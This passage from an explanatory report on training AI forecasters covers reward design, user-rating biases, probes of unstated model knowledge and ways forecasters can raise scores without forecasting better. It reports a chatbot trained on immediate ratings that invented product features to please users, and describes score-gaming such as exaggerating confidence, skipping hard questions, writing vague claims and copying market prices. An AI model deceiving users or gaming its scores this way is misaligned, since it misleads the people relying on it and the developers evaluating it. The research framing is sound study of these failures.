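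Without any training, the original model scored 0.671 when a program guided its research and updating, which was more than half of the full improvement. Training GLM-4.5-Air with OpenForecaster's method made it slightly worse on this test, at 0.765, although it did better on another set of questions. Ye and colleagues suggest that a model trained on articles someone else has selected doesn't learn to search. The model trained with OpenForecaster's method made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the original model.

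### Whether single outcomes damage reasoning

Despite these gains, some researchers doubt that single outcomes are a good reward. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to forecast the winners of American football games in progress. They attribute the failure of training on actual results to noise in single results and to updates that corrupted the model's reasoning.

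The mechanism is plausible because the algorithm adjusts every word of an answer. When an event with a 70% chance doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time, the answer with the lowest forecast has the highest advantage. Training then makes all the reasoning in that answer more likely, however weak its arguments. Turtel and colleagues saw related damage in their Polymarket experiment. Without the division by the standard deviation, their model avoided extreme forecasts but sometimes switched between English and Chinese or wrote gibberish. Adding penalties for gibberish, foreign text and missing explanations reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

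Singh and colleagues replaced the result of the game with the share of past teams that won from a similar situation. They also stopped the updates from affecting the reasoning, either by having the model forecast without reasoning or by applying updates only to the final number. The version without reasoning became as well calibrated as the betting market.

The first change greatly reduces noise. At a 70% chance of winning, a win rate calculated from 400 similar situations in separate games has a variance of about 0.0005, compared with 0.21 for a single result. But using a win rate as the reward has the same limitation as using a market price. Suppose teams in a situation have won 70% of the time, but this team has just lost its best player and its chance is really 55%. A forecast of 70% would earn the highest reward under the win rate, whereas 55% would earn the highest average reward under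 actual results. In the football experiment, a simple table of win rates got the same Brier score as the trained model, so the model seems to have learned little beyond the table.

The opposite view is that noise averages out. *we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares forecasting with how language models first learn to predict text. A model is sometimes penalised for an excellent prediction because the next word is a typo, but it learns well over many examples. The analogy supports using single outcomes, but group-relative training provides much less feedback, because one outcome has to guide thousands of words of reasoning, while in text prediction the model gets feedback on the probability it gave each word.

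Differences between the experiments probably explain much of the disagreement.

| | Football experiment | News experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Many plays share one game's result | Thousands of mostly separate events |
| Comparable past cases | Plentiful | Few or none |
| Value of reading and reasoning | Low, since a table does as well | Potentially high |
| Standard of success | Calibration of a betting market | Improvement over an untrained model |

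The first row matters because, when a game ends in an upset, a hundred plays can all push the model in the same wrong direction. The last row means the results don't strictly conflict, since a model can improve a great deal from a poor starting point and still be much worse than a market, as Turtel and colleagues' model was. FutureWorld's small models also improved with single outcomes, so the football model's size alone doesn't explain its failure.

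The choice between frequencies and actual outcomes as the reward depends mainly on whether a reliable frequency exists. A hospital with records of thousands of similar patients could use a frequency to reduce noise. Nobody can calculate a useful frequency for whether two particular countries will sign a ceasefire by March, so actual outcomes are the better reward there. With either reward, a developer could also keep updates away from the reasoning. None of the news experiments tested this, so its value for questions that need more reasoning is unknown.

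### What forecasters represent but don't state

It is also an open question how much a forecaster needs its written reasoning. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained on outcomes using news questions from the OpenForecaster project. The model was overconfident, stating about 50% confidence on average when only 37% of its answers were correct.

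They trained a probe, a small program that reads the numbers inside the model as it processes text, to predict whether each answer would prove correct. The probe's calibration error was 0.044, against 0.093 for the model's stated confidence, but the two separated correct answers from wrong ones equally well. For this model, the probe therefore mainly improved the calibration of the probabilities, and a simple correction of the stated confidence might have done as well. In a separate test on mathematics problems, corrected confidence was slightly better calibrated than the probe.

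The evidence for unstated knowledge is stronger in GLM-4.5-Air, which had no special training in forecasting. The probe ranked a correct answer above a wrong one with probability 0.783, compared with 0.691 for the model's stated confidence. The probe still did better after Sarfati and colleagues removed cases in which the reasoning already contained a probability that the probe could have picked up.

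They also tested whether the written reasoning reflects the evidence behind a forecast by removing one news article at a time. In 460 cases, removing an article changed Eternis-Forecaster's stated probability by more than five percentage points. In 107 of these cases (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it normally does between repeated answers. Their measure compares words and characters, so it could miss a small but important change in the argument. When they inserted a false article, the model usually treated it as true, but nearly always cited it openly.

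In a larger version with 32 billion parameters, much of the forecast didn't depend on written reasoning. When Sarfati and colleagues made the model answer immediately, its answer matched the one it most often gave after reasoning on 67% of the questions. Its confidence was also nearly the same. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on questions similar to its training data, and by less on others. Skipping the reasoning when the immediate answers were concentrated on one candidate cut the generated text by 30% to 47% without reducing accuracy.

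These results may not apply to the strongest current models, or to systems that search for new evidence as they reason. For forecasters like this one, they make the football researchers' choice to drop the reasoning look less harmful. They also limit what a user can learn from an explanation, which may be persuasive even if the model would have given the same probability without it.

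## What user feedback rewards

Users can rate a forecast highly because its explanation is persuasive, even if the explanation had no effect on the probability. Ratings appeal to developers because users give them within seconds, while outcomes can take months. What a model learns from ratings depends on how much users knew when rating the forecasts.

### Before the outcome, after it and over a long record

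Foresight feedback is a rating a user gives before seeing the outcome, while hindsight feedback is given afterwards. A user can also look back over many forecasts and judge the forecaster as a whole.

| When the user judges | What the judgment can reflect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | Clarity, relevance, mistakes the user can spot | Whether the probability was right |
| After one outcome | False statements that events exposed, and which way the forecast leaned | Whether 70% or 90% was the better number |
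| After several hundred outcomes | Calibration and discrimination | What went wrong in any single forecast |

A foresight rating can't depend on the outcome. If the user knows nothing about the event, the rating depends only on the answer, so the same answer gets the highest rating whether the true probability is 10% or 90%.

Users who do know something can supply real information, for example by noticing that an election forecast overlooks a candidate's withdrawal. But they may also reward agreement with their own opinion. Suppose the reward is minus the Brier score, minus k times the squared gap between the forecast and the user's opinion u. The best report is then

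q = (p + ku)/(1 + k)

If k is 0.25 and the user's estimate is 90%, a forecaster whose own estimate is 70% does best by reporting 74%. Training on market prices has the same weakness, but market prices reflect more information than most users have.

A long record carries much more information than a short one, but few people could judge it by eye. It takes about 140 outcomes to show that a forecast of 80% is too high for events with a 70% chance. A developer who has collected that many will learn more from a proper score than from anyone's impression.

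### A small bonus for confidence

Suppose a developer rewards a forecaster with minus its Brier score, and users add a bonus of b times q because they like a confident "yes". If the event has probability p, the expected reward is

bq − (q − p)² − p(1 − p)

This rises with q as long as b is greater than 2(q − p), so the best report is

q = p + b/2

With a bonus of b = 0.2, a forecaster that believes an event is 70% likely reports 80%. The exaggeration worsens its expected Brier score by 0.01 but raises its ratings by 0.02. For unlikely events, users who like confidence reward low numbers instead, and the best report is p − b/2. With b = 0.2, the forecaster therefore never reports anything between 40% and 60%. It reports 61% when it believes 51%, and 39% when it believes 49%. It reports 100% for anything it believes is more than 90% likely, and 0% for anything less than 10% likely.

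Collecting more ratings doesn't help. Averaging over thousands of users removes the luck in the outcomes but leaves the bonus untouched.

Under the log score, a forecaster who believes p and gets a bonus of bq for reporting q does best by reporting the q that satisfies q = p + bq(1 − q). With b = 0.2, a forecaster who believes 70% reports 74%, and one who believes 95% reports only 96%. No bonus of this kind can make 100% the best report, because the penalty for false certainty is unlimited. The log score therefore protects best against inflated reports at extreme probabilities, where the Brier score protects least.

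User ratings do more damage when they are used without a proper score. Users who have seen the outcome may praise whoever leaned the right way. If their praise grows with the probability given to that outcome, it rewards exaggeration, as the linear score does. If they praise every forecast on the right side of 50% equally, they are measuring accuracy after rounding, on which forecaster B and the overconfident C tied. Even a slight preference for confidence would then put C ahead.

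Psychologists have suggested reasons why people might side with the more extreme forecaster. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) cites an argument by Gideon Keren and Karl Teigen that extreme probabilities appeal to people because they separate the possible answers more sharply. *Framing effect in evaluation of others' predictions* discusses a theory that people rely on the gist of a statement more than its exact wording. For example, someone who remembers only "rain is likely" can't later tell a 75% forecast from a 90% one.

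### Confident advisers find more buyers

In the best-known experiment, from Price and Stone's *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), college students compared two fictional financial advisers who each gave the probability that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors*, the advisers made about the same number of correct predictions across 24 stocks, but two-thirds of the students would have preferred to hire the overconfident one.

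In the last of three experiments, the students also tended to credit the overconfident adviser with more correct predictions. This suggests that judgments based on a record may be unreliable, since the adviser's confidence affected how the students perceived the record.

Competition makes advisers more overconfident. Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, ran experiments in which some advisers competed to sell advice and others each had a single customer. Both groups were overconfident, which helped them sell, but the competing advisers exaggerated more, even when the advisers differed in quality.

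A press account in Isegoria's *People prefer confidence to expertise* (2009) describes one such market, run by Moore. Volunteers earned cash for guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they could buy advice from one of four other volunteers. Before buying, they could see how confident each adviser was but not the adviser's guess. The more confident advisers sold more, so advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. A longer extract in Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* adds that buyers in the later rounds tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but that their preference for confidence outweighed this.

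Training on human feedback resembles this market in that answers compete for approval, because raters often choose between two answers to the same question.

### When overconfidence backfires

In other experiments, people did punish confident advisers for mistakes. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues studied courtroom testimony in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), and Jarrett (2007) describes the design in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In one experiment, 48 students read one of four versions of a transcript. They found a confident witness more credible than a hesitant one if the witness had made no error, but less credible if the witness had made one. In a second experiment, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from two witnesses. They believed the confident witness until they learned that both had been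 wrong about something else, and then they found the hesitant one more credible.

Sah and colleagues repeated the test with real incentives. They asked 184 people to estimate weights from photographs, with help from a fictional adviser who was either right about all of the first five photographs or wrong about all of them. The adviser's stated confidence averaged either 95% or 30%. Participants then rated the adviser's credibility out of 5.

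| Adviser | Right about the first five | Wrong about the first five |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 4.00 | 2.23 |
| Hesitant | 3.67 | 2.84 |

Confidence helped the accurate adviser and hurt the inaccurate one. A second experiment, with 377 people, varied whether participants could learn how accurate the adviser was. When they couldn't, the adviser's accuracy made no difference, and participants moved their estimates 93% of the way toward a confident adviser's answer and 60% of the way toward a hesitant one's.

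A third group could give up one lottery ticket to find out how accurate the next piece of advice was. They did so about 22% of the time, and less often when the adviser sounded confident. Of those with a confident adviser, 35% checked at least once, compared with 53% of those with a hesitant one. Confidence therefore made people less likely to look for evidence that could have discredited the adviser. If an AI service keeps its track record on a separate page, probably few users will look at it.

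These experiments also made overconfidence unusually easy to spot, because an adviser who claims 95% confidence and then errs five times in a row is clearly unreliable. Users would probably catch Forecaster C too, which says 99% but is right 80% of the time, because it has an 89% chance of making at least one mistake in ten forecasts. But a forecaster that says 80% and is right 70% of the time will make about three mistakes in ten when users expect two, and hardly anyone would notice. The risk of being caught should therefore deter gross overconfidence much more than the ten-point exaggeration that a small bonus produces.

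How an adviser expresses confidence also matters. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle et al., 2019) reports five experiments in which overconfident people made a better first impression than cautious ones. After participants learned how well each person had performed, they turned against those who had stated their confidence in words. They still preferred those who had shown it only through tone and posture, except when that behaviour was clearly tied to a claim that could prove false. A chatbot's authoritative writing style may work in a similar way, since users can't check tone against outcomes as they can a stated probability of 95%.

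### What people dislike about uncertainty

A different reply is that people don't dislike uncertain advice itself. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants forecast uncertain events with the help of advice. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range, a numerical probability or a statement that one event was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to choose the one whose advice was uncertain.

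In a later paper, *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...* (2023), the same researchers measured whether people follow such advice. They ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants, and in ten the advice came from a statistical model. In some studies, participants predicted the total points in an American football game and then saw the model's best guess, such as 45. Half also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. All participants could then submit either their own prediction or the model's, and they earned money for accuracy. In 11 of the 12 studies, people who saw a range followed the advice at least slightly more, though the difference wasn't always significant. The effect didn't depend on how good the advice was or on whether people knew the adviser's past results.

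This suggests that AI forecasters don't have to hide uncertainty to be useful, but it doesn't remove the pull toward overconfidence. Gaertig and Simmons compared advice that included a measure of uncertainty with advice that didn't, while Price and Stone compared moderate probabilities with extreme ones, so users could welcome a probability and still prefer 90% to 70%.

Users also differ in how they respond to confidence. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that reflective thinkers consider moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation is fairly certain. A developer whose raters are mostly reflective might therefore find that confidence raises ratings less, or even lowers them. Few developers could know the size or direction of this effect without testing for it.

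### Outcome bias and wet bias

People also judge the thinking behind a decision partly by its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, called this outcome bias. In five studies, students read about medical decisions or gambles and their results. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had had, but they still rated the thinking as better and the decision maker as more competent when the result was good.

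The first of those studies had only 20 participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 and found the same bias, this time showing each person only one version of a case. This is closer to how people rate forecasts, since they never see how the same forecast would have looked after the opposite outcome.

Outcome bias adds noise to hindsight feedback and can also skew it in one direction. One in twenty patients with a 5% risk of death will die. If a doctor relies on a forecast of that risk and the patient dies, the family may condemn the forecast, but no one complains about the same forecast for the nineteen who survive.

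User complaints can make forecasts too cautious. Some commercial weather services predict rain more often than it falls, probably because people resent getting soaked after a low forecast much more than carrying an umbrella on a dry day. This is called wet bias, and government forecasts don't have it. If a missed wet day counts w times as much as a false alarm, the best report when the chance of rain is p is wp/(wp + 1 − p), the same formula that describes an impatient forecaster. With w = 4, a 10% chance of rain becomes a forecast of 31%.

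The confidence bonus of 0.2 would turn the same 10% forecast into 0%. User feedback can therefore push a forecast too high or too low, depending on whether users mostly reward decisiveness or punish unpleasant surprises, so the same model could err in one direction on rain and in the other on stocks.

### Raters and reward models in 2023 and 2024

Early research on chatbots found a bias towards confident answers in people's ratings and in the reward models that developers train to predict those ratings. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write product descriptions, summaries and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure. Judged against the researchers' own careful checks, paid raters missed more factual errors in the authoritative versions. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had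 a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't prove that assertiveness raised the quality ratings, because better answers may also sound more assertive.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) used a public reward model to score the openings of answers to questions about capital cities. Plain openings such as "It's" averaged 4.03, openings that stressed certainty averaged 0.82, and hedged openings such as "I think it's" averaged −1.86. The human ratings behind the reward model showed a much weaker bias against hedges, which appeared in 5.02% of the answers that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. The raters didn't favour explicit claims of certainty, so their bias was specifically against hedging.

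People may treat an answer as certain when it gives no indication of confidence. In the same paper, 25 people decided whether to rely on an imaginary AI assistant for difficult questions about capitals. They relied on it about 90% of the time, whether its answers expressed certainty or gave no indication of confidence. When its answers expressed doubt, they looked up the answer about 90% of the time.

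Zhou and colleagues then had other groups of 25 people play 50 rounds, with feedback after each. In one group, the assistant gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. People made the right choice 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% in the later ones, although the assistant's confidence was reliable by then. Another group, whose assistant was too hesitant at first, recovered to 98% in the later rounds. The groups were small, but the result suggests that early overconfidence can make people use forecasts less well even after the forecasts become reliable.

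In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached random confidence scores to answers, either 0 to 3 or 7 to 10 on a ten-point scale. Reward models consistently gave the same answer a higher reward when its confidence score was high, even if raters had rejected that answer. Models trained on human feedback also stated high confidence more often than they had before that training.

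Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The other removes the confidence score before the reward model rates the answer, then calculates

reward = r + 2(r − a)(s − 0.5)

where r is the rating, a is a running average of past ratings and s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. Both remedies reduced calibration error while keeping accuracy about the same or better. But the second formula is a straight line in s. A model that expects its answer to rate above average earns the most by stating 100%, and one that expects a below-average rating earns the most by stating 0%. The remedy stops a model from claiming high confidence in everything, but it doesn't reward an honest 70%.

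These experiments used old models, and outsiders can't repeat them on the leading AI companies' reward models, which are private. De Neufville still listed overconfidence among the flaws of AI forecasters in 2026, but human ratings may not be the cause. Training without human raters also produces overconfidence when it divides rewards by their spread or rewards only correct answers. The evidence about users is also indirect, since most of it concerns human advisers, simple statistical models or imaginary assistants.

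### Chatbots that pleased users and served them badly

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the clearest comparison of foresight and hindsight feedback in *RLHS*. They argue that people who rate advice immediately are predicting how well it will turn out, and that the advice influences this prediction. A chatbot can therefore earn a better rating by making users too optimistic. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows raters a simulated outcome before they rate the advice.

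Researchers trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping version, each case has three products with different prices and eight features. Only the chatbot can see all the details.

1. The user asks about a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot answers.

2. The user chooses one of the products or buys nothing.

3. With hindsight feedback, a simulator reveals whether the product meets the requirement. With foresight feedback, this step is missing.

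4. A rater compares two such interactions and picks the better one. Training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers like those in the preferred interaction.

A larger language model played the users, the raters and the simulator. Liang and colleagues separately measured how well each choice served the user, which they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest was $400 scores 0.8.

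With foresight feedback, satisfaction rose steadily during training while true utility fell. In the shopping version, utility ended below zero, meaning that users would have done better to buy nothing. The chatbot had learned to invent good features and play down bad ones. In one example, it said two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction and utility rose together, and the chatbot correctly said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution. The restaurant and course versions showed the same contrast between the two kinds of feedback.

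Liang and colleagues then tested two trained shopping chatbots on 200 real people, assigning half to each. Participants rated their chatbot after deciding and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Trained on foresight feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
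| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were nearly equal, so a company that looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. Training on shopping alone also changed the chatbots' behaviour elsewhere. On an unrelated test of whether models invent facts (higher is better), the original model scored 0.44, the foresight version 0.43 and the hindsight version 0.50.

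### What hindsight can't fix in a forecast

The models in these experiments had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the real participants received answers that the chatbots had generated in advance. Larger models might resist the pressure to deceive, or deceive more skilfully. More importantly, the shopping tasks didn't involve chance, as forecasting does. If a chatbot says a television has 8K resolution and it doesn't, the chatbot was wrong. But one dry day doesn't prove a 70% forecast of rain wrong, and a rater who thinks it does will reward exaggeration, much as the linear score does.

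Simulated outcomes also teach a forecaster the simulator's probabilities, even when they are wrong. If a simulator makes it rain in 80% of cases when the true probability is 70%, the best report under a proper score is 80%. A developer who already had a simulator with the right probabilities would have little need for the forecaster. Simulation is still useful for teaching honesty about facts. As Liang and colleagues argue, a simulator's errors give the chatbot no incentive to deceive, because they don't depend on what the chatbot told the user.

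Some outcomes also stay hidden, just as a lender doesn't find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. In the test with real people, those who didn't buy anything got no new information before giving their second rating, so they had no new reason to mark down a chatbot that had talked them out of a good purchase. Similarly, a forecaster that scares a user away from a good investment may never get a bad rating for it.

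Real outcomes avoid the simulator's errors, but a developer who has them can calculate a proper score directly. Hindsight ratings are still worth collecting to measure what y doesn't record, such as whether the explanation contained claims that turned out false or the forecast arrived in time to be useful.

### Keeping ratings away from the number

A developer can use outcomes to train the probability and user feedback to train everything else. Users are the best judges of whether an explanation is clear, answers their question and tells them what to watch for next. They also find mistakes. If a user reports that the forecaster overlooked a bankruptcy filing, the developer can check the claim and add the document to the evidence. Treating the complaint as a low rating would lose that information and penalize the rest of the answer.

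Showing raters two explanations for the same probability is one way to separate their preference for an explanation from their preference for a number. Any bonus that depends only on the number is then the same for both and can't affect the choice. Removing the number before the rating, as Leng and colleagues did with confidence scores, has a similar effect.

Neither method stops an explanation from sounding more certain than the forecast it accompanies. A developer could test for this by hiding the forecast probability and asking readers what probability the explanation seems to support. If the forecast is 70% and readers typically answer 90%, the explanation is overstated, even if they liked it. Rewarding explanations for a small gap between the forecast and readers' answers would favour accurate wording over persuasive wording. The developer can run this test the same day, without waiting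 for the outcome, but it checks only whether the explanation matches the forecast. The forecast itself still has to be scored when the event resolves.

Training on explanations can still shift the probabilities, because the same model usually produces both. The football researchers applied their updates only to the final probability. A developer could instead apply ratings only to the explanation, or have a separate model write it. Either way, the developer can test for a shift by giving the forecaster the same open questions before and after feedback training. If many of its answers have moved toward 0% or 100% although the evidence hasn't changed, the ratings are probably affecting the probabilities, and the developer can reverse the update before any of the questions resolve.

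## Raising the score without forecasting better

If user ratings can't affect the probability, the forecaster's only reward for it is the proper score. Even then, the forecaster does best by reporting the probability it believes only if someone else sets the question, it can't affect the recorded outcome, and its reward is the expected score. A forecast that causes a bank run breaks the second condition, and a bonus for confidence breaks the third. A forecaster can also gain by competing for first place, choosing its questions, or exploiting mistakes in the record. Even an honest forecaster can score well by copying a forecast that users already have.

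### Competing for first place

Contests and leaderboards usually reward rank. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance and another who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report their beliefs honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which it considers 20% likely. If it reports 95% instead, it wins if the event happens, which it considers 80% likely.

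Linked questions make the problem worse. Suppose two candidates are equally likely to win an election, and a contest asks ten questions about policy in the following year. Each question has an 80% chance of resolving "yes" if the first candidate wins and 20% if the second does. Before the election, a calibrated forecaster says 50% to all ten, while a gambler bets on the first candidate and says 80% to all ten.

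| Forecast on every question | Expected Brier score if the first candidate wins | If the second wins | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.34 |

The gambler has a much worse expected score, but it beats 0.25 whenever at least seven answers are "yes". This happens 88% of the time if the first candidate wins and almost never otherwise. Against nine calibrated rivals, the gambler comes first 44% of the time. An honest forecaster in its place would tie with the other nine and win a random tiebreak 10% of the time. If each candidate has a different gambler betting on them, the honest forecasters together have only a 12% chance of producing the winner, however many of them there are.

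Asking more questions about the same election doesn't reduce a lone gambler's chance of first place. With a hundred such questions, that chance rises to 50%. It falls to 7% if the hundred questions are spread over ten unrelated elections, and to about 0.1% if all hundred are unrelated.

People do use such strategies. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games, who modelled the other entries as well as the games and searched for the submission most likely to win a prize. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who also aimed to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer. Paleka and colleagues consider it unclear whether language models do the same, because the models' forecasts on related questions aren't very consistent.

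A developer can get the same result even if no forecaster is strategic. If some versions of a model happen to lean toward one candidate and others toward the other, the version with the best score after the election will probably be one that leaned toward the winner. A developer who chose that version for its score would be deploying an overconfident model.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no fixed rule for picking a winner can always give forecasters a strict incentive to be honest. Their solution is a lottery in which better scores buy better odds. With n forecasters and the Brier score, each one's chance of winning is

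(1 + rivals' average score − own score) / n

In the election example, gambling now lowers a forecaster's chance of winning from 10% to 9.1%. But the lottery is poor at finding the best forecaster. A forecaster with perfect foresight would win only 12.5% of the time against nine rivals who say 50%. A second version holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough questions, it almost always picks the best forecaster. But its guarantee of honesty assumes that learning one answer wouldn't change anyone's forecast of another, which isn't true when the questions depend on the same election.

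Developers choosing a model can compare average scores instead of awarding a prize, and they can treat all the questions that depend on one election as a single group when calculating uncertainty. Paleka and colleagues also recommend testing over several separate periods, each with a different forecast date, so that no single election affects all of them.

### Answering only the easy questions

A forecaster can improve its average Brier score by skipping the most uncertain questions. Even if it knows an event's true probability p, its expected score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a toss-up and 0.0475 for an event with a 95% chance. On a test with equal numbers of both, a forecaster that knows these probabilities and answers everything averages 0.149, while one that knows just as much but skips the toss-ups averages 0.0475.

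Training can teach a model to decline every question. If the reward is minus the Brier score and declining earns zero, no answer can earn more than declining. FutureWorld avoids this by giving a reward of −1 when the model doesn't state a valid probability.

A smaller penalty for declining a question may not be enough. If the penalty is c and the forecaster's probability is p, it gains by declining whenever p(1 − p) is greater than c. With a penalty of 0.16, it would decline every question where p is between 20% and 80%. With a penalty of 0.25, it never gains by declining. ForecastBench in effect applies the 0.25 penalty. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that the benchmark fills in missing forecasts with 50% and lists only models that answered at least 95% of the questions.

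Declining can be useful, for example when a medical model passes a puzzling case to a specialist. The hospital can then score the model and the specialist together on all patients, and report how many cases the model declined.

If forecasters choose their own questions, a developer can subtract the score of a reference forecast on the same questions, so that easy ones earn little credit. This doesn't completely remove the advantage of choosing. Dominus found that the average ForecastBench entry did better relative to the market when the price was close to 50% than when it was close to 0% or 100%. The difference was 0.035 Brier points, about twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. Requiring everyone to answer the same questions is safer.

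### Writing safe or vague claims

Some systems write the claims they forecast. Such a system could score well by giving 99% to "it will rain somewhere in Scotland this month", or by predicting that "tensions will continue", which a lenient resolver would nearly always accept as true.

Training on outcomes might itself push a model toward such safe forecasts. Reddy and Karmakar (2026) tested this in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, using short computer programs. A simple statistical model gave the probability that each program would produce the right output for at least two of eight inputs. The researchers then ran the programs to check these claims and refitted the model on the results. They repeated this for twelve rounds of 1,920 claims each.

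Calibration error fell by 40%, from 0.0064 to 0.0039, while discrimination rose by 98%, from 0.051 to 0.101. In a larger replication, discrimination rose by 70% and calibration improved again. Learning from outcomes therefore made the forecasts more informative, as a strictly proper score should. But the researchers fixed the form of the claims and acknowledge that they didn't test a system that chooses which claims to make. The outcomes also involved no chance, since a given program always passes or always fails.

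Reddy and Karmakar propose explicitly rewarding discrimination to discourage vague claims. But a system that can write its own claims could still get perfect calibration and the highest possible discrimination by giving 100% to ten claims that the sun will rise and 0% to ten claims that it won't. Subtracting a reference forecast's score would remove this advantage, because anyone would give the same answers. Vague claims need a different remedy, such as having someone else write the resolution criteria before the system states a probability.

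### Copying the crowd

Copying a market price isn't dishonest, and the price may be a forecaster's best estimate if it has no better information. But the copied price is only useful to users who haven't already seen it.

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reports that GPT-4.5 ranked first among language models on ForecastBench's market questions in autumn 2025, ahead of several newer models. It submitted the exact market price it was shown for 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within 0.5 percentage points of the price. ForecastBench has a separate leaderboard for models that don't receive prices.

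Dominus calculated that a forecaster that submitted the market price it was shown would have scored 70.9 on market questions in August 2026 on ForecastBench's index, where always saying 50% scores 50. About three-quarters of leaderboard entries scored no higher. ForecastBench's own models scored 51.5 without the prices and 68.1 with them, so they would have scored higher by submitting the prices unchanged. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi AI's system scored 76.6.

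Two good forecasters can reach the same number independently, so a forecast close to the market price doesn't prove copying. Such agreement is especially likely on ForecastBench because half of its market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%. Good Judgment complains that the institute's July announcement left open whether the top systems forecast independently.

The simplest check is to subtract the forecaster's Brier score from the market's, so that a forecaster who copies the market price gets exactly zero. The market price must be from the time of the forecast. On ForecastBench, prices on the day forecasts were due had a Brier score of 0.0767, while the prices shown to entrants, which were ten days older, had a score of 0.0843. A forecaster could therefore seem to beat the older price just by looking up the new one.

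This comparison also doesn't change the ranking of forecasters who answered the same questions, so a forecaster who copies the market can still rank above one with useful independent information. Suppose the market's typical error is 10 percentage points and an AI system's is 14, and the errors are unrelated. The system's expected Brier score is worse than the market's by 0.010. But a combined forecast that gives the market two-thirds of the weight and the system one-third beats the market by 0.003, while combining the market with a copy of its own forecast would bring no improvement.

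*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a similar real case. On a set of questions from heavily traded markets, its AI system was less accurate than the market price. The best combination of the two still gave the system about a third of the weight, and on questions not used to set the weights, the combination was more accurate than either alone. On ForecastBench, where the system beat the market, adding the price to its forecasts didn't help.

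Developers should use the combined forecast to test a forecaster, not to reward it. Suppose the market price is 60%, the forecaster's own estimate is 70%, and its forecast gets one-third of the weight. If the reward is the Brier score of the combined forecast, reporting 90% gives the best expected score, because it moves the combination to 70%. Rewarding the forecaster for how much its own score beats the market's doesn't encourage this exaggeration, but in group-relative training it also doesn't discourage copying the price. The market's score is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the group's average. A developer who wants independent forecasts has to hide the price during training.

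### Predicting the resolver's mistakes

A score depends on the recorded outcome, so a forecaster scores best by reporting the probability that the resolver will record a "yes". Suppose a resolver searches the news and misses one in ten events that happened, marking them "no". An event with a 70% chance of happening then has a 63% chance of being recorded as a "yes", so the forecaster should report 63%. A model trained on these records would learn to underestimate the probability of such events.

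Random errors in resolving questions also change the best report. If the resolver reverses 5% of answers, the best report for an event with a 99% chance is 94%. Paleka and colleagues show that when such errors occur, a forecaster scored by the log score can gain by capping its honest forecasts. If the error rate is 5% and true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the best caps are about 9% and 91%.

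Automated resolvers do make errors at roughly this rate. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had three AI agents research the answers to 1,499 questions and a fourth settle disagreements. A human expert checked 100 of the answers and found four errors. One "yes" should have been "no", one "no" should have been "yes", and two questions should have been cancelled because the permitted sources lacked the necessary data. From this sample, the researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

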